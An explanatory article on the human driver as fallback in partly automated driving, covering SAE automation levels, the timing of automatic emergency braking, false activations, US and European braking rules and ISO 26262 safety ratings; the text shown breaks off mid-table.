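# The human driver as fallback in partly automated driving

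## What does it mean for the driver to be the fallback?

Driver assistance systems warn of danger, brake or steer briefly in an emergency, or steer and control speed for long stretches while a person supervises. Their sensors can fail in heavy rain, dense fog or strong sunlight, and their software cannot handle every situation on the road. In almost every car on sale with such a system, the driver must handle whatever the system cannot handle or does not detect, an arrangement called driver fallback. It is usually combined with limited authority, which restricts when, for how long and how strongly the system may act, and determines whether the driver can override it.

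Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It is the current edition of SAE's standard J3016, which divides driving automation into six levels by who does which part of the driving.

### One stopped car, five arrangements

A broken-down car is stopped in a motorway lane, and a second car approaches from behind at 120 km/h, about 33 metres per second. At 100 metres, the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, is three seconds. Stopping takes roughly 70 metres of hard braking on a dry road, so the driver or the automation has to start braking within about a second.

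Suppose the second car has only forward collision warning, which sounds an alarm if its sensors detect that a crash ahead looks likely. The driver watches the road, and only the driver can brake. If the alarm fails to sound, an attentive driver has lost nothing, because they weren't relying on it.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) adds a second step. It is an intervention system, which means it acts briefly in an emergency and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, describes a common sequence in which the system first warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not react in time. The driver still watches the road and has the first chance to respond. One could fairly call the machine the fallback here, since it covers for a driver who has missed the stopped car. But the driver is also the machine's fallback. If the system fails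 to intervene when needed (a missed activation), only the driver can brake. If it intervenes when not needed (a false activation), the driver has to override it, for example by turning the wheel. Even after a successful stop, the driver may need to act, because the car may creep forward toward the obstacle.

With partial automation, the second car steers and controls its speed continuously, typically by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the vehicle ahead. The driver watches both the road and the system. If the system detects the stopped car, it brakes first. If it does not, it may give no warning, and the driver must notice the error unaided. This is called a silent failure. Someone driving manually can brake on seeing the stopped car, but a supervising driver also has to work out whether the system has detected it, and any time spent waiting to find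 out leaves less time for braking.

In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted driving mode failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in an expressway lane in Jiangxi Province, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The collision killed a family of three, and official investigators blamed mainly over-reliance on the system and distraction.

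With conditional automation, the person may stop supervising under set conditions, such as dense traffic on a motorway, and the system detects the stopped car and responds to it. The previous edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), gives a similar example. A system built for traffic jams reaches a crash scene that it cannot get past. It issues a take-over request (a "request to intervene" in the standard), and the person takes the wheel and drives around the scene. The system should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Researchers call the interval from the request, or from the critical event, to the person's first deliberate control action the take-over time. If the person never responds, some vehicles will stop in their own lane.

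The case is harder when a conditional system fails to detect the stopped car. It then sends no request to take over, and the driver had no duty to be watching the road. The design provides no human fallback for this error, so the system itself has to be relied on far more.

In a car with no driver, the automated system is also the fallback. It monitors the road, responds first, and, when something breaks, performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring the vehicle to a safer state. In one SAE example, a driverless vehicle turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. A remote assistant may suggest a path around an obstruction, but the system still does the driving.

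### The SAE levels

In the September 2026 edition, SAE International describes the levels roughly as follows:

- Level 0: no driving automation.
- Level 1: support for steering or speed. The driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed.
- Level 2: support for steering and speed together, with the same supervision.
- Level 3: automated driving under defined conditions. A human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.
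- Level 4: automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a human to drive in order to reduce risk.
- Level 5: automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive.

Level 2 is partial automation and Level 3 is conditional automation. SAE's committee reworded these one-line descriptors to make the differences between levels clearer, and warns readers not to treat them as the definitions.

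The definitions in the 2021 edition are based on what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed but can recognise and respond to only some objects and events, so the driver completes that part of the task. A Level 3 system performs the whole task within its operational design domain, the conditions (type of road, speed, weather, time of day) its makers designed it for. A Level 4 system can also perform the fallback itself.

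Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who watches the road, not in what the driver's hands are doing. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, tells people using Level 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

According to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021, and Waymo launched the first Level 4 taxi service in 2020. Kommersant lists no Level 5 system as of early 2026.

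Under J3016, the level applies to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The manufacturer assigns the level to state its design intent, and SAE's committee holds that no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. The human roles are also design intentions. In SAE's account, a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. J3016 therefore describes what the driver is supposed to do, not whether people can do it, and SAE states that the document is not a safety standard.

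### Why emergency braking has no level of its own

A car that can brake by itself may still be Level 0, because the level describes the driver's role. SAE reserves the term "driving automation" for systems that perform part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. In the 2021 edition, "sustained" means both between and across external events, so the system responds to the vehicle ahead, carries on driving, and then responds to the next event. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does nothing for months and then brakes for a second or two. Electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance also intervene only momentarily. SAE International acknowledges that such systems "perform automated functions", but excludes them because a momentary intervention leaves the driver with the same job as before. Ordinary cruise control is also excluded because it holds a speed without responding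 to anything on the road.

*Automated driving*, an early SAE summary of the standard, already leaves out warnings and momentary interventions on the grounds that they do not change the human driver's role.

This is a sensible way to sort human roles, but it groups warning chimes with systems that can brake hard, and their errors have different consequences. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, regards an occasional needless warning as tolerable as long as drivers keep trusting the warnings, whereas abrupt braking for no reason can endanger the traffic behind. The difference concerns what engineers call controllability, which is how likely the driver and others involved are to avoid harm when a system goes wrong.

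The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) distinguishes functions that inform the driver, functions that act continuously, and functions that intervene in an emergency. An informing function, such as collision warning, can affect the car only through the driver, who may ignore it. A continuously acting function, such as partial automation, shares the driving with a person for minutes or hours. An emergency function, such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), controls the brakes or steering directly, but only for a moment and only when a crash is close. Each of these groups can fail in different ways.

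A car can have functions from all these groups at once. A car with partial automation may well also have emergency braking, so it would hit the stopped car on the motorway only if the cruise control, the emergency brake and the driver all failed to respond in time. The cruise control and emergency brake may not fail independently, however, since they may share sensors and processors.

### Three jobs under one word

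SAE International uses "fallback" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In the 2021 edition, it means the response to a system failure or to leaving the conditions for which the system was designed. SAE does not count a passing lapse as a failure if it comes from the built-in limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature. If a Level 2 car misses a stopped vehicle because its makers never equipped it to detect one, nothing has failed in SAE's terms, and the driver who brakes is only doing the driver's share of the task. Driver fallback in the wider sense includes such cases too. The distinction makes no practical difference to a driver about to hit the stopped vehicle, but it matters a good deal in later disputes about what went wrong.

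In that wider sense the word covers three jobs.

With warnings or AEB, the fallback is a driver who is already steering, using the pedals and watching the road. If the system fails, the driver carries on as in a car without it.

With partial automation, the driver is the fallback and must supervise the feature, noticing problems without relying on a warning. SAE defines supervising as monitoring the feature, responding when it does something inappropriate, and completing the rest of the driving task. Some faults do trigger a warning. In one of SAE's examples, a camera fails and a message appears just as the steering support switches off, so the driver must steer immediately. Manufacturers often add driver monitoring, which senses the hands, eyes or head to judge whether the driver is attentive.

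In conditional automation, the fallback is a user who is expected to take over when the system issues a request. SAE asks this person to be receptive, which it distinguishes from monitoring. Someone can notice a ringing telephone, for example, without having watched it. The user must also respond to evident vehicle faults, such as a tyre blow-out that pulls the car to one side, even if the system issues no request. A person absorbed in a film might not notice a less dramatic fault, such as a tyre slowly going flat.

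| The person's role | Must watch the road? | What prompts action | Time the design allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver who never stopped driving (warning, AEB) | Yes, as in any car | What the driver sees, sometimes helped by an alarm | As much as the driver's own attention leaves |
| Supervisor (partial automation) | Yes, and the system as well | What the driver notices; an alert may never come | None guaranteed |
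| User called back by a request (conditional automation) | No | A take-over request or an evident vehicle fault | At least several seconds after a request; none after a sudden fault |

Of the two roles that automation has created, the supervisor's is becoming more common. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes carmakers expanding hands-free systems that leave the driver responsible. The trade calls these systems "Level 2+", a label outside SAE's scheme. Meanwhile, BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's 7 Series facelift, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. S&P Global attributes the decline of Level 3 to cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the liability that manufacturers take on.

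Among systems that steer and brake for long stretches, partial automation requires the least of the machine, which is allowed to miss things because the driver is supposed to catch them. It may also demand the most attention from the driver, who has to watch continuously, with very little to do, for an error that could happen at any moment or not at all that year.

In *Development of a Modular Tool for Safety Assessments of Human-Machine-Interaction*, Wiggerich, of BASt, explains why being the fallback differs from ordinary driving, using the example of a car that slows by itself for a roundabout. A driver who brakes feels the car respond and decides whether to give way while braking. A supervisor watches the car slow down, has less information, and must judge at the last moment whether to step in. The car now does the easy part of the task, and the human must do the hard part without the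 braking that used to lead up to it.

Improving the system does not obviously help the driver act as the fallback. BMW's 2016 system in the 5 Series could adjust speed to road signs only after the driver confirmed it. The later version Wiggerich describes can do so without any input, and also slows for bends and roundabouts. Each such change is a small convenience, but it also removes a reason to stay involved. Wiggerich quotes the researchers Seppelt and Victor: "the better the automation, the less attention drivers will pay". His paper proposes a way of assessing cars and draws on other people's experiments, so it makes the worry plausible but does not establish how large the effect is on real roads. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on automated vehicle safety, raises a similar concern about design. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he writes that the key is making sure the supervisor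 can intervene effectively when needed, which he calls "easier said than done".

Conditional automation makes the fallback role difficult in a different way. The user no longer has to watch the road, but when a takeover is needed, they have to turn away from a film or an email, understand the traffic and act within the seconds that the system can keep driving.

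## When does an emergency system take over the brakes?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is less demanding for the driver than conditional automation because the driver never stops driving. Its designers have to decide when the car should brake if the driver hasn't. A system that brakes too early will sometimes brake unnecessarily, but one that brakes too late won't prevent the crash.

### From detection to full braking

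*Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, on model-year 2015 Cadillacs. Each car has a long- and mid-range radar, two short-range radars and a camera behind the windscreen. Radar is generally good at measuring an object's distance and how fast the gap is closing, while a camera is better at identifying the object.

A single radar echo might come from a car, a metal plate in the road or nothing, so the software does not usually act on one reading. It tracks the suspected object across readings and updates its estimate of the probability that the object exists. Each reading that fits raises the estimate, and each reading in which the object does not appear lowers it. Agreement between radar and camera raises it a lot, unless the same thing caused a false detection in both.

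The object also has to be in the car's path. A vehicle parked on the outside of a bend may be straight ahead of an approaching car, but the car will miss it by following the road. The software therefore predicts the car's path, typically from its speed and rate of turn, and where the other vehicle will be when the car gets there.

The system then calculates the time to collision. The simplest calculation assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, which can be badly misleading. In one crash that Flannagan and colleagues recorded, a Cadillac Escalade was travelling at 22 mph, 21 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 18 mph. Distance divided by closing speed gives nearly 12 seconds, which seems safe. The vehicle ahead then slowed at 3 m/s², the Escalade's driver did not react, and the time to collision fell to about one second. A useful calculation has to include acceleration, and the software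 has to repeat it many times a second.

The response escalates as the time runs down. The Cadillacs flash a red alert on the windscreen and vibrate the seat or beep. If the driver still has not braked, the cars can brake lightly and then fully. A companion function, brake assist, adds force when the driver stamps on the pedal. In the Escalade's case, moderate automatic braking began just as the driver's foot moved to the brake, and brake assist then took over. The car still hit the vehicle ahead at a closing speed of just over 10 mph.

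Another crash in the study began at a higher speed, with a Cadillac SRX travelling at 56 mph (90 km/h) behind a vehicle that was going 22 mph and slowing, possibly to turn off a rural road. The alert came about three seconds before the projected collision. The driver lifted off the accelerator 0.64 seconds after the alert and braked at 1.36 seconds, 0.16 seconds after automatic braking had started. Driver and system together slowed the car at an average of 7.1 m/s², and it hit the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 11 mph.

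### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

How late is too late? Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a. It stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Dividing that distance by the speed gives the time to collision at which braking must begin:

t_brake = v/(2a)

On a dry road, a good car can brake at about 9 m/s². To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has to start braking at least 0.77 seconds before it would reach the obstacle at its current speed. At 100 km/h, it has to start at least 1.54 seconds before. Doubling the speed doubles this time and quadruples the braking distance. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving ahead at a constant speed, the calculation uses the closing speed instead.

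Steering works differently. To get past, the car has to move sideways by some distance y before it arrives. Under a constant lateral acceleration a_y it moves ½·a_y·t² in a time t, so the last moment is:

t_steer = √(2y/a_y)

At a lateral acceleration of 7 m/s², which is a violent swerve, a car takes about 0.72 seconds to move 1.8 metres sideways, roughly the width of a car. Speed does not appear in the formula, so the time is the same at 50 and at 100 km/h. In the motorway example, a driver travelling at 120 km/h could still swerve around the broken-down car from about 24 metres away, long after it had become impossible to stop.

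At about 46 km/h, the last moment to avoid a crash by braking is also the last moment to avoid it by steering. At lower speeds, a driver can still avoid the crash by braking after it is too late to steer, and at higher speeds the reverse is true. A system that brakes only once a crash is unavoidable must wait until it is too late for either.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Impact speed if full braking waits until the crash is unavoidable |
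| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s | 0.72 s | 0 (the car just stops) |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.72 s | 13 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 0.93 s | 0.72 s | 28 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 0.72 s | 52 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.72 s | 73 km/h |

The last column is calculated from the same physics. A car travelling at speed v that starts braking with deceleration a at a time to collision t is v·t from the obstacle, and hits it at a speed of √(v² − 2a·v·t).

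These figures assume ideal conditions. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up force, the last moment to brake comes about 0.15 seconds earlier. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, a car travelling at 100 km/h has to start braking at 2.8 seconds to stop in time. Many drivers would never swerve at 7 m/s², and at 4 m/s² the last moment to steer moves to 0.95 seconds. But a driver who needs to move only half a car's width can wait until about 0.5 seconds. The software usually cannot tell how hard the driver is willing to swerve or how far they need to move.

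### What waiting buys and what it costs

Waiting to brake makes errors rarer, partly because the sensors get more readings from closer range, so a phantom object has more chances to disappear. Waiting also rules out more of the harmless reasons for a driver's behaviour. A driver closing fast on a lorry two seconds before a collision may not have seen it or may be about to overtake, and the sensors can record the same speeds and distances in both cases. Braking hard then would rescue an inattentive driver but startle one who was about to pull out. By half a second before a collision, hardly any drivers are still planning to overtake.

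At low speed, the system can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still avoid the crash, because braking works later than steering does. At 50 km/h, a car that waits this long hits at 13 km/h, and at 100 km/h it hits at 73 km/h. Crash energy is proportional to the square of speed, so even at 100 km/h this late braking removes nearly half of it, which may well save a life. To avoid a crash at 100 km/h, the system has to brake about 0.8 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer clear.

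A warning can come earlier than automatic braking, since a needless warning does far less harm than needless braking. It also has to come earlier, because the driver needs time to react. A driver who takes a second to react and then needs 1.54 seconds of braking must get the warning at about 2.5 seconds, when even more drivers have the situation under control.

### Why rare emergencies make false activations hard to avoid

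Better sensors help, but they have to be extremely accurate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centred Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one close approach in a thousand would end in a crash, and that a system detects 99% of those but also reacts to 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 close approaches, it reacts to 99 real emergencies and 999 harmless situations. Only about 9% of its reactions are justified, even though the system is 99% accurate.

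Suppose a car meets one real emergency per 100,000 km and its emergency braking system catches 90% of them. Over a million kilometres, the car meets ten emergencies and the system brakes correctly in nine. For 90% of its interventions to be justified, the system can make only one false activation over that distance. With ten false activations, fewer than half of its interventions would be justified.

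A limit of one false braking per million kilometres is very demanding. At an average of 50 km/h, that distance takes 20,000 hours, so software that reassessed the road ten times a second could brake wrongly only once in 720 million assessments. Even so, if a careful driver gets into a real emergency only once in a million kilometres, the system would brake wrongly about as often as rightly. That driver has much less reason to trust it than one who gets into emergencies more often.

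Parasuraman and his co-authors wrote about warnings. The arithmetic carries over to braking, where each error costs more. A designer can demand stronger evidence before the car acts, which brings more missed activations, or let the car wait for the evidence to improve, which brings later braking. An intervention system can live with either, because the driver should be braking anyway. (Limiting how hard or how long the car brakes is another option, and affects controllability.)

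### Warning, mitigation and avoidance

Grover, Knight and colleagues (2008), in *Automated Emergency Brake Systems*, described this trade-off for the European Commission at a time when mainly expensive cars had such systems. They worked at TRL, a British transport research organisation, and divided the systems into three categories:

- Forward collision warning detects a potential collision and alerts the driver. They ranked it as the least risky, because a false detection affects only how the driver reacts to the system and what they think of it.
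- Collision mitigation brakes only after a collision has become inevitable, whatever anyone does with the brakes or the steering wheel. They expected smaller benefits than from avoidance, at lower risk, since the system takes control very close to the collision, when its sensing is likely to be more reliable.
- Collision avoidance brakes early enough to stop before the impact. They expected the largest benefits here and also the highest risk, because a false activation can endanger other road users.

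The ranking follows from the timing and still describes the problem well. It is less useful for sorting products, because a single system can be an avoidance system in town and a mitigation system on the motorway. Grover and colleagues noted that some cars could already avoid collisions in slow traffic. The impact speeds above suggest that this came first because a car travelling at 30 km/h can wait until the last possible moment to brake and still stop.

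Grover and colleagues did not test any systems, and they left out human factors. They did suggest that sensors on many cars might interfere with one another on a busy road, a problem that a test with one car could not reveal.

### A year with 1,021 Cadillacs

Flannagan and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and General Motors, counted how often a real system braked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published their report. Five of the nine authors worked for General Motors, which made the cars.

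The study's method suits rare events. Researchers emailed owners of 2015 Cadillacs who subscribed to OnStar, General Motors' in-car communication service, and offered a free year of service in return for data. Owners of 1,021 cars agreed. For about a year, whenever automatic braking or brake assist came on, the car saved four seconds of data in 50 steps, including speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and pedal use, but no video. The cars covered 11.9 million miles (19 million km).

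In all that driving there were 1,237 events, or 1.04 per 10,000 miles, a little over one per car per year. Automatic braking alone accounted for 78% of them, brake assist alone for 21%, and both together for the rest. Of the 1,021 cars, 44% had no events.

Most of the events were also tiny. More than half happened at 10 mph or less, many of them in driveways and on local roads. Flannagan and colleagues concentrated on the 370 "key" events that began above 10 mph and lasted at least 0.16 seconds, and 65% of the cars never had one. Even these were mostly minor:

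| What came on in key events | Number | Average duration | Average speed reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic braking alone | 244 | 0.34 s | 1 mph or less |
| Brake assist alone | 116 | 0.44 s | 3 to 4 mph |
| Both | 10 | 1.27 s | 16 mph |

Full-strength automatic braking at higher speeds occurred in only six events, or one per two million miles. In 205 of the key events, the car only braked lightly for about a third of a second. The evidence for a crash may have appeared and then gone away. Flannagan and colleagues suggest that these brief activations leave room to refine the software, as long as it does not then miss real emergencies.

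The pattern was different in the 20 events with the biggest drop in speed. The driver braked in 18 of them, and in 13 of those braked hard enough to trigger brake assist. Nine of the 20 ended with a gap of a metre or less, including the two crashes. So in the cases that mattered most, the system usually added force when a driver was braking too late or too weakly, and seldom braked for a driver who did nothing.

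The number of false activations is much harder to determine, because without video nobody could check what was on the road. Flannagan and colleagues marked one of the 20 largest events as potentially unwanted. They also looked for places where a car had braked more than once, since a feature such as a bridge might repeatedly trigger the system. They found 55 such places, 48 of them in driveways and parking lots, and none involved more than one car. They concluded that unwanted activations caused by features of the road did not appear to be a significant problem. This evidence is weak, if only because a thousand cars scattered over 46 states will rarely use the same stretch of road.

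### Would drivers come to rely on it?

Drivers may pay less attention as automation improves, but Flannagan and colleagues think emergency braking is unlikely to have this effect. They argue that a driver would have to see a system work often enough to justify relying on it, and most of these drivers saw it work once a year or never.

In an earlier study of almost 2,000 vehicles, the same group found that drivers got an urgent collision warning about every 70 miles. At the Cadillacs' average mileage, that would be roughly three warnings a week, compared with about one key braking event every three years. If drivers learn to rely on either system, it is probably the warnings.

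The argument is a good one about learning from experience, but people also trust things they have never seen in action, such as airbags. An advertisement or a salesman can create expectations of a system before it has ever activated. The conclusion is plausible but untested, because the study did not measure whether drivers followed more closely or looked away more as the year went on.

Drivers left full braking capability enabled for 96% of driving time, and only 17 cars spent most of their trips with it off. This was the factory setting, so the figures show only that few owners found the system annoying enough to disable it in a menu.

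All this depends on the system braking late. A car that intervenes earlier will intervene more often, and its driver will have more chances to get used to it.

### The American rule for earlier braking

In 2021 Congress told the US Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance technology. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). As Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise it, new cars and light trucks must:

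- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in the same lane at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h);
- brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian;
- detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. In TRL's terms, its no-contact requirement calls for avoidance at motorway speed, where mitigation used to be the norm. In tests with a stationary vehicle ahead, the car must stop without contact from up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver. From 70 to 100 km/h, the test driver also brakes moderately after the warning. To stop from 80 km/h, the car must start braking at least 1.23 seconds before impact, half a second before the last moment to steer away, so a system that waits until the crash is unavoidable cannot meet the requirement.

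The rule also requires tests for false activations. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and between two parked cars. The system must not slow it in either case by more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) beyond the driver's own braking. These are sensible checks for two known causes of radar error, but they give almost no indication of how often a car will brake for no reason in ordinary traffic. To show with 95% confidence that false activations happen less than once per million kilometres, a manufacturer would need about three million kilometres of driving without one.

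Carmakers objected at once. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule and asked for requirements closer to Europe's. Its president, John Bozzella, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, the group calls stopping from 62 mph without contact unrealistic and says that, without substantial changes, the standard will make cars behave unpredictably and erratically.

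The complaint about erratic behaviour is reasonable because, at 100 km/h, any system that reliably avoids contact has to brake while some drivers are still planning to steer. How often this would happen is an empirical question that depends on how well the software can recognise a driver who is about to change lanes.

NHTSA granted some of the petitions' requests and clarified some requirements in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024), but Harris and colleagues describe the standard as largely unchanged. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

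On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the headline, the extension is not final, and the proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication. In the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA.

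The tests show missed or late braking, which supports the carmakers' claim that the standard is hard to meet. They do not show that meeting it would make cars brake erratically. NHTSA is asking for data on that risk, including false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The proposal keeps the no-contact requirement for now.

Safety campaigners are unhappy for the opposite reason. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the extension an "unnecessary delay" and finds it hard to reconcile with the government's hurry to deploy self-driving vehicles that also depend on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

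### The European alternative

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union applies to all new cars, requires much less at high speed. A car must avoid a stationary vehicle at up to about 40 km/h. At 60 km/h, the highest speed for which the regulation sets requirements, the car may still hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h.

These limits are quite close to what a car can achieve if it brakes only once the driver can no longer steer clear. The requirement to avoid a collision entirely ends just below 46 km/h, the speed above which a driver can still steer clear after it is too late to brake. From 60 km/h, a car that waited until the last moment to steer would hit at about 28 km/h under ideal conditions, so the permitted 35 km/h leaves some room for slower brakes. A manufacturer can therefore pass the European test with a system that almost never overrides a driver who could still avoid the collision.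 Under the regulation, designers must also avoid automatic braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. If the collision can be foreseen in time, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking.

The drawback is that the regulation guarantees no protection on a motorway, so legally required safety there still depends on the driver. Many cars exceed the regulation's requirements. FMVSS 127 would make that extra performance mandatory, but it would also bring a greater risk of unnecessary braking.

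### Investigations of unwanted braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened two investigations into unexpected braking. One covered Honda Accords and CR-Vs whose owners reported emergency braking with nothing in the way, and NHTSA widened it to about three million vehicles in April 2024. The other covered Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, after 354 complaints of sudden braking. Many of the Tesla drivers were using adaptive cruise control or partial automation at the time, so their complaints concern continuous control more than emergency braking, but the risk to the driver behind is much the same.

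Trucks have the same problem, and they are heavier than cars. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking without an obstacle. In some cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. In comments on a separate plan to require AEB on heavy trucks, drivers said that guardrails on a bend or the shadow of an overpass had triggered the brakes.

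None of these counts gives a rate. Eighteen complaints could come from a rare fault or from a common one that most drivers don't report, and the complaints don't include the distance the trucks covered. An owner's report also can't establish that the road was clear, since the sensors may have detected something the driver missed. To compare a real system with a target such as one false activation per million kilometres, investigators would need the recorded sensor data and the total distance driven.

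## Why does limited authority lower the reliability a system needs?

Automatic emergency braking can fail to brake when it should or brake when it shouldn't, and only the second adds danger. If it misses a broken-down car three seconds ahead on the motorway, the driver has the same view, brakes and time to react as in a car without the system. If it brakes hard on a clear road, it creates an emergency, mainly for whoever is behind.

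Unwanted braking may already have hurt people. In its investigation of Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks, NHTSA reviewed 347 vehicle reports that included 24 crashes, 13 injuries and one death, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*. These reports do not establish that unwanted braking caused the harm.

A system's failure to intervene is harmless only if the driver has not come to rely on the system. Drivers probably don't rely on emergency braking, since most of the Cadillac drivers in the Michigan study went a year without seeing a significant intervention.

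When a system drives continuously, doing nothing is as dangerous as doing the wrong thing, so the system has to avoid both. Suppose lane centring is steering a car round a motorway bend with a radius of 800 metres at 120 km/h, loses the lane markings and lets the wheel straighten. The car needs about 1.4 m/s² of sideways acceleration to follow the bend. Without it, a car 1.8 metres wide starts to leave a 3.5-metre lane after about 1.1 seconds. In a car without lane centring, the driver would have been steering all along.

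### What the driver's help is worth

A simple product gives the number of crashes that a system's errors cause:

crashes per km = errors per km × share of errors that nobody corrects in time

Suppose a manufacturer will accept at most one crash per 100 million km from unwanted braking (an invented figure). If the people involved avoid a crash in 99% of cases, the system may brake wrongly once per million km. If they avoid one in 90% of cases, the limit is once per 10 million km. If they can never avoid one, the limit is once per 100 million km.

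Limited authority affects the second factor because people can correct a weak or brief error more easily than a strong or long one. It also makes the remaining crashes less severe. The calculation excludes missed activations by an emergency system, since the system did not cause the danger. An emergency brake that activates in only 70% of emergencies is worse than one that activates in 90%, but its missed activations do not create a new hazard.

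### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers do a rougher version of this calculation under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics. In Part 3, ISO (2018), the International Organization for Standardization, has them rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones with survival uncertain).
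- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how much time a car spends in the situation, or how often it gets into it. E2 covers situations that take up less than 1% of driving time, and E4 those that take up more than 10%.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. In C1, more than 99% of average drivers or other road users can avoid harm. In C2 it is 90 to 99%, and in C3 fewer than 90%.

The severity, exposure and controllability classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Ordinary quality management (QM) is enough for the mildest combinations. ISO prints the result as a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. This works because each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a factor of ten, so adding classes resembles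 multiplying probabilities.

The rating leaves out how often the system fails, because the ASIL sets a requirement for the failure rate. Part 5 of the standard, for example, gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for ASIL D and per 10 million hours for ASIL C.

These rules reflect the asymmetry between the two errors. Engineers may use C0, which requires no ASIL, when a driver assistance system is merely unavailable and the car remains safe to drive. When a protective system such as an airbag fails during a crash, ISO also lets engineers count only the extra injury, not the harm the crash would have done anyway.

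### Unintended full braking at 120 km/h

A fault could make a car travelling at 120 km/h brake at 9 m/s² with nothing in its way. If another car is following 33 metres behind, a gap of one second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the first car will be 49 km/h slower by the time the second starts braking. Even if the second car then brakes just as hard, it will hit the first at that speed difference, 3.2 seconds after the first began braking.

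The severity is probably S3, since ISO's examples for that class include a rear or front collision at medium speed. If there is doubt between S2 and S3, ISO tells engineers to pick the higher class. The exposure is E4, because many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on motorways. This counts all motorway driving, rather than only the minutes with another car close behind or only those on a wet road, because ISO warns against dividing situations so finely that the ASIL drops.

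The controllability is C3 because the driver behind cannot stop in time and the driver in front can do little. If the driver in front needs 1.5 seconds to press the accelerator and cancel the braking, the car has by then slowed by 49 km/h. The severity, exposure and controllability ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

The ratings below are for the same error under several braking limits. They are illustrative, and a manufacturer's own analysis could differ by about one class.

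| What the system can do | Time to impact if nobody reacts | If the driver behind brakes fully after 1.5 s | Plausible rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake at 9 m/s² to a standstill | 2.7 s | Crash at a closing speed of 49 km/h | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D |
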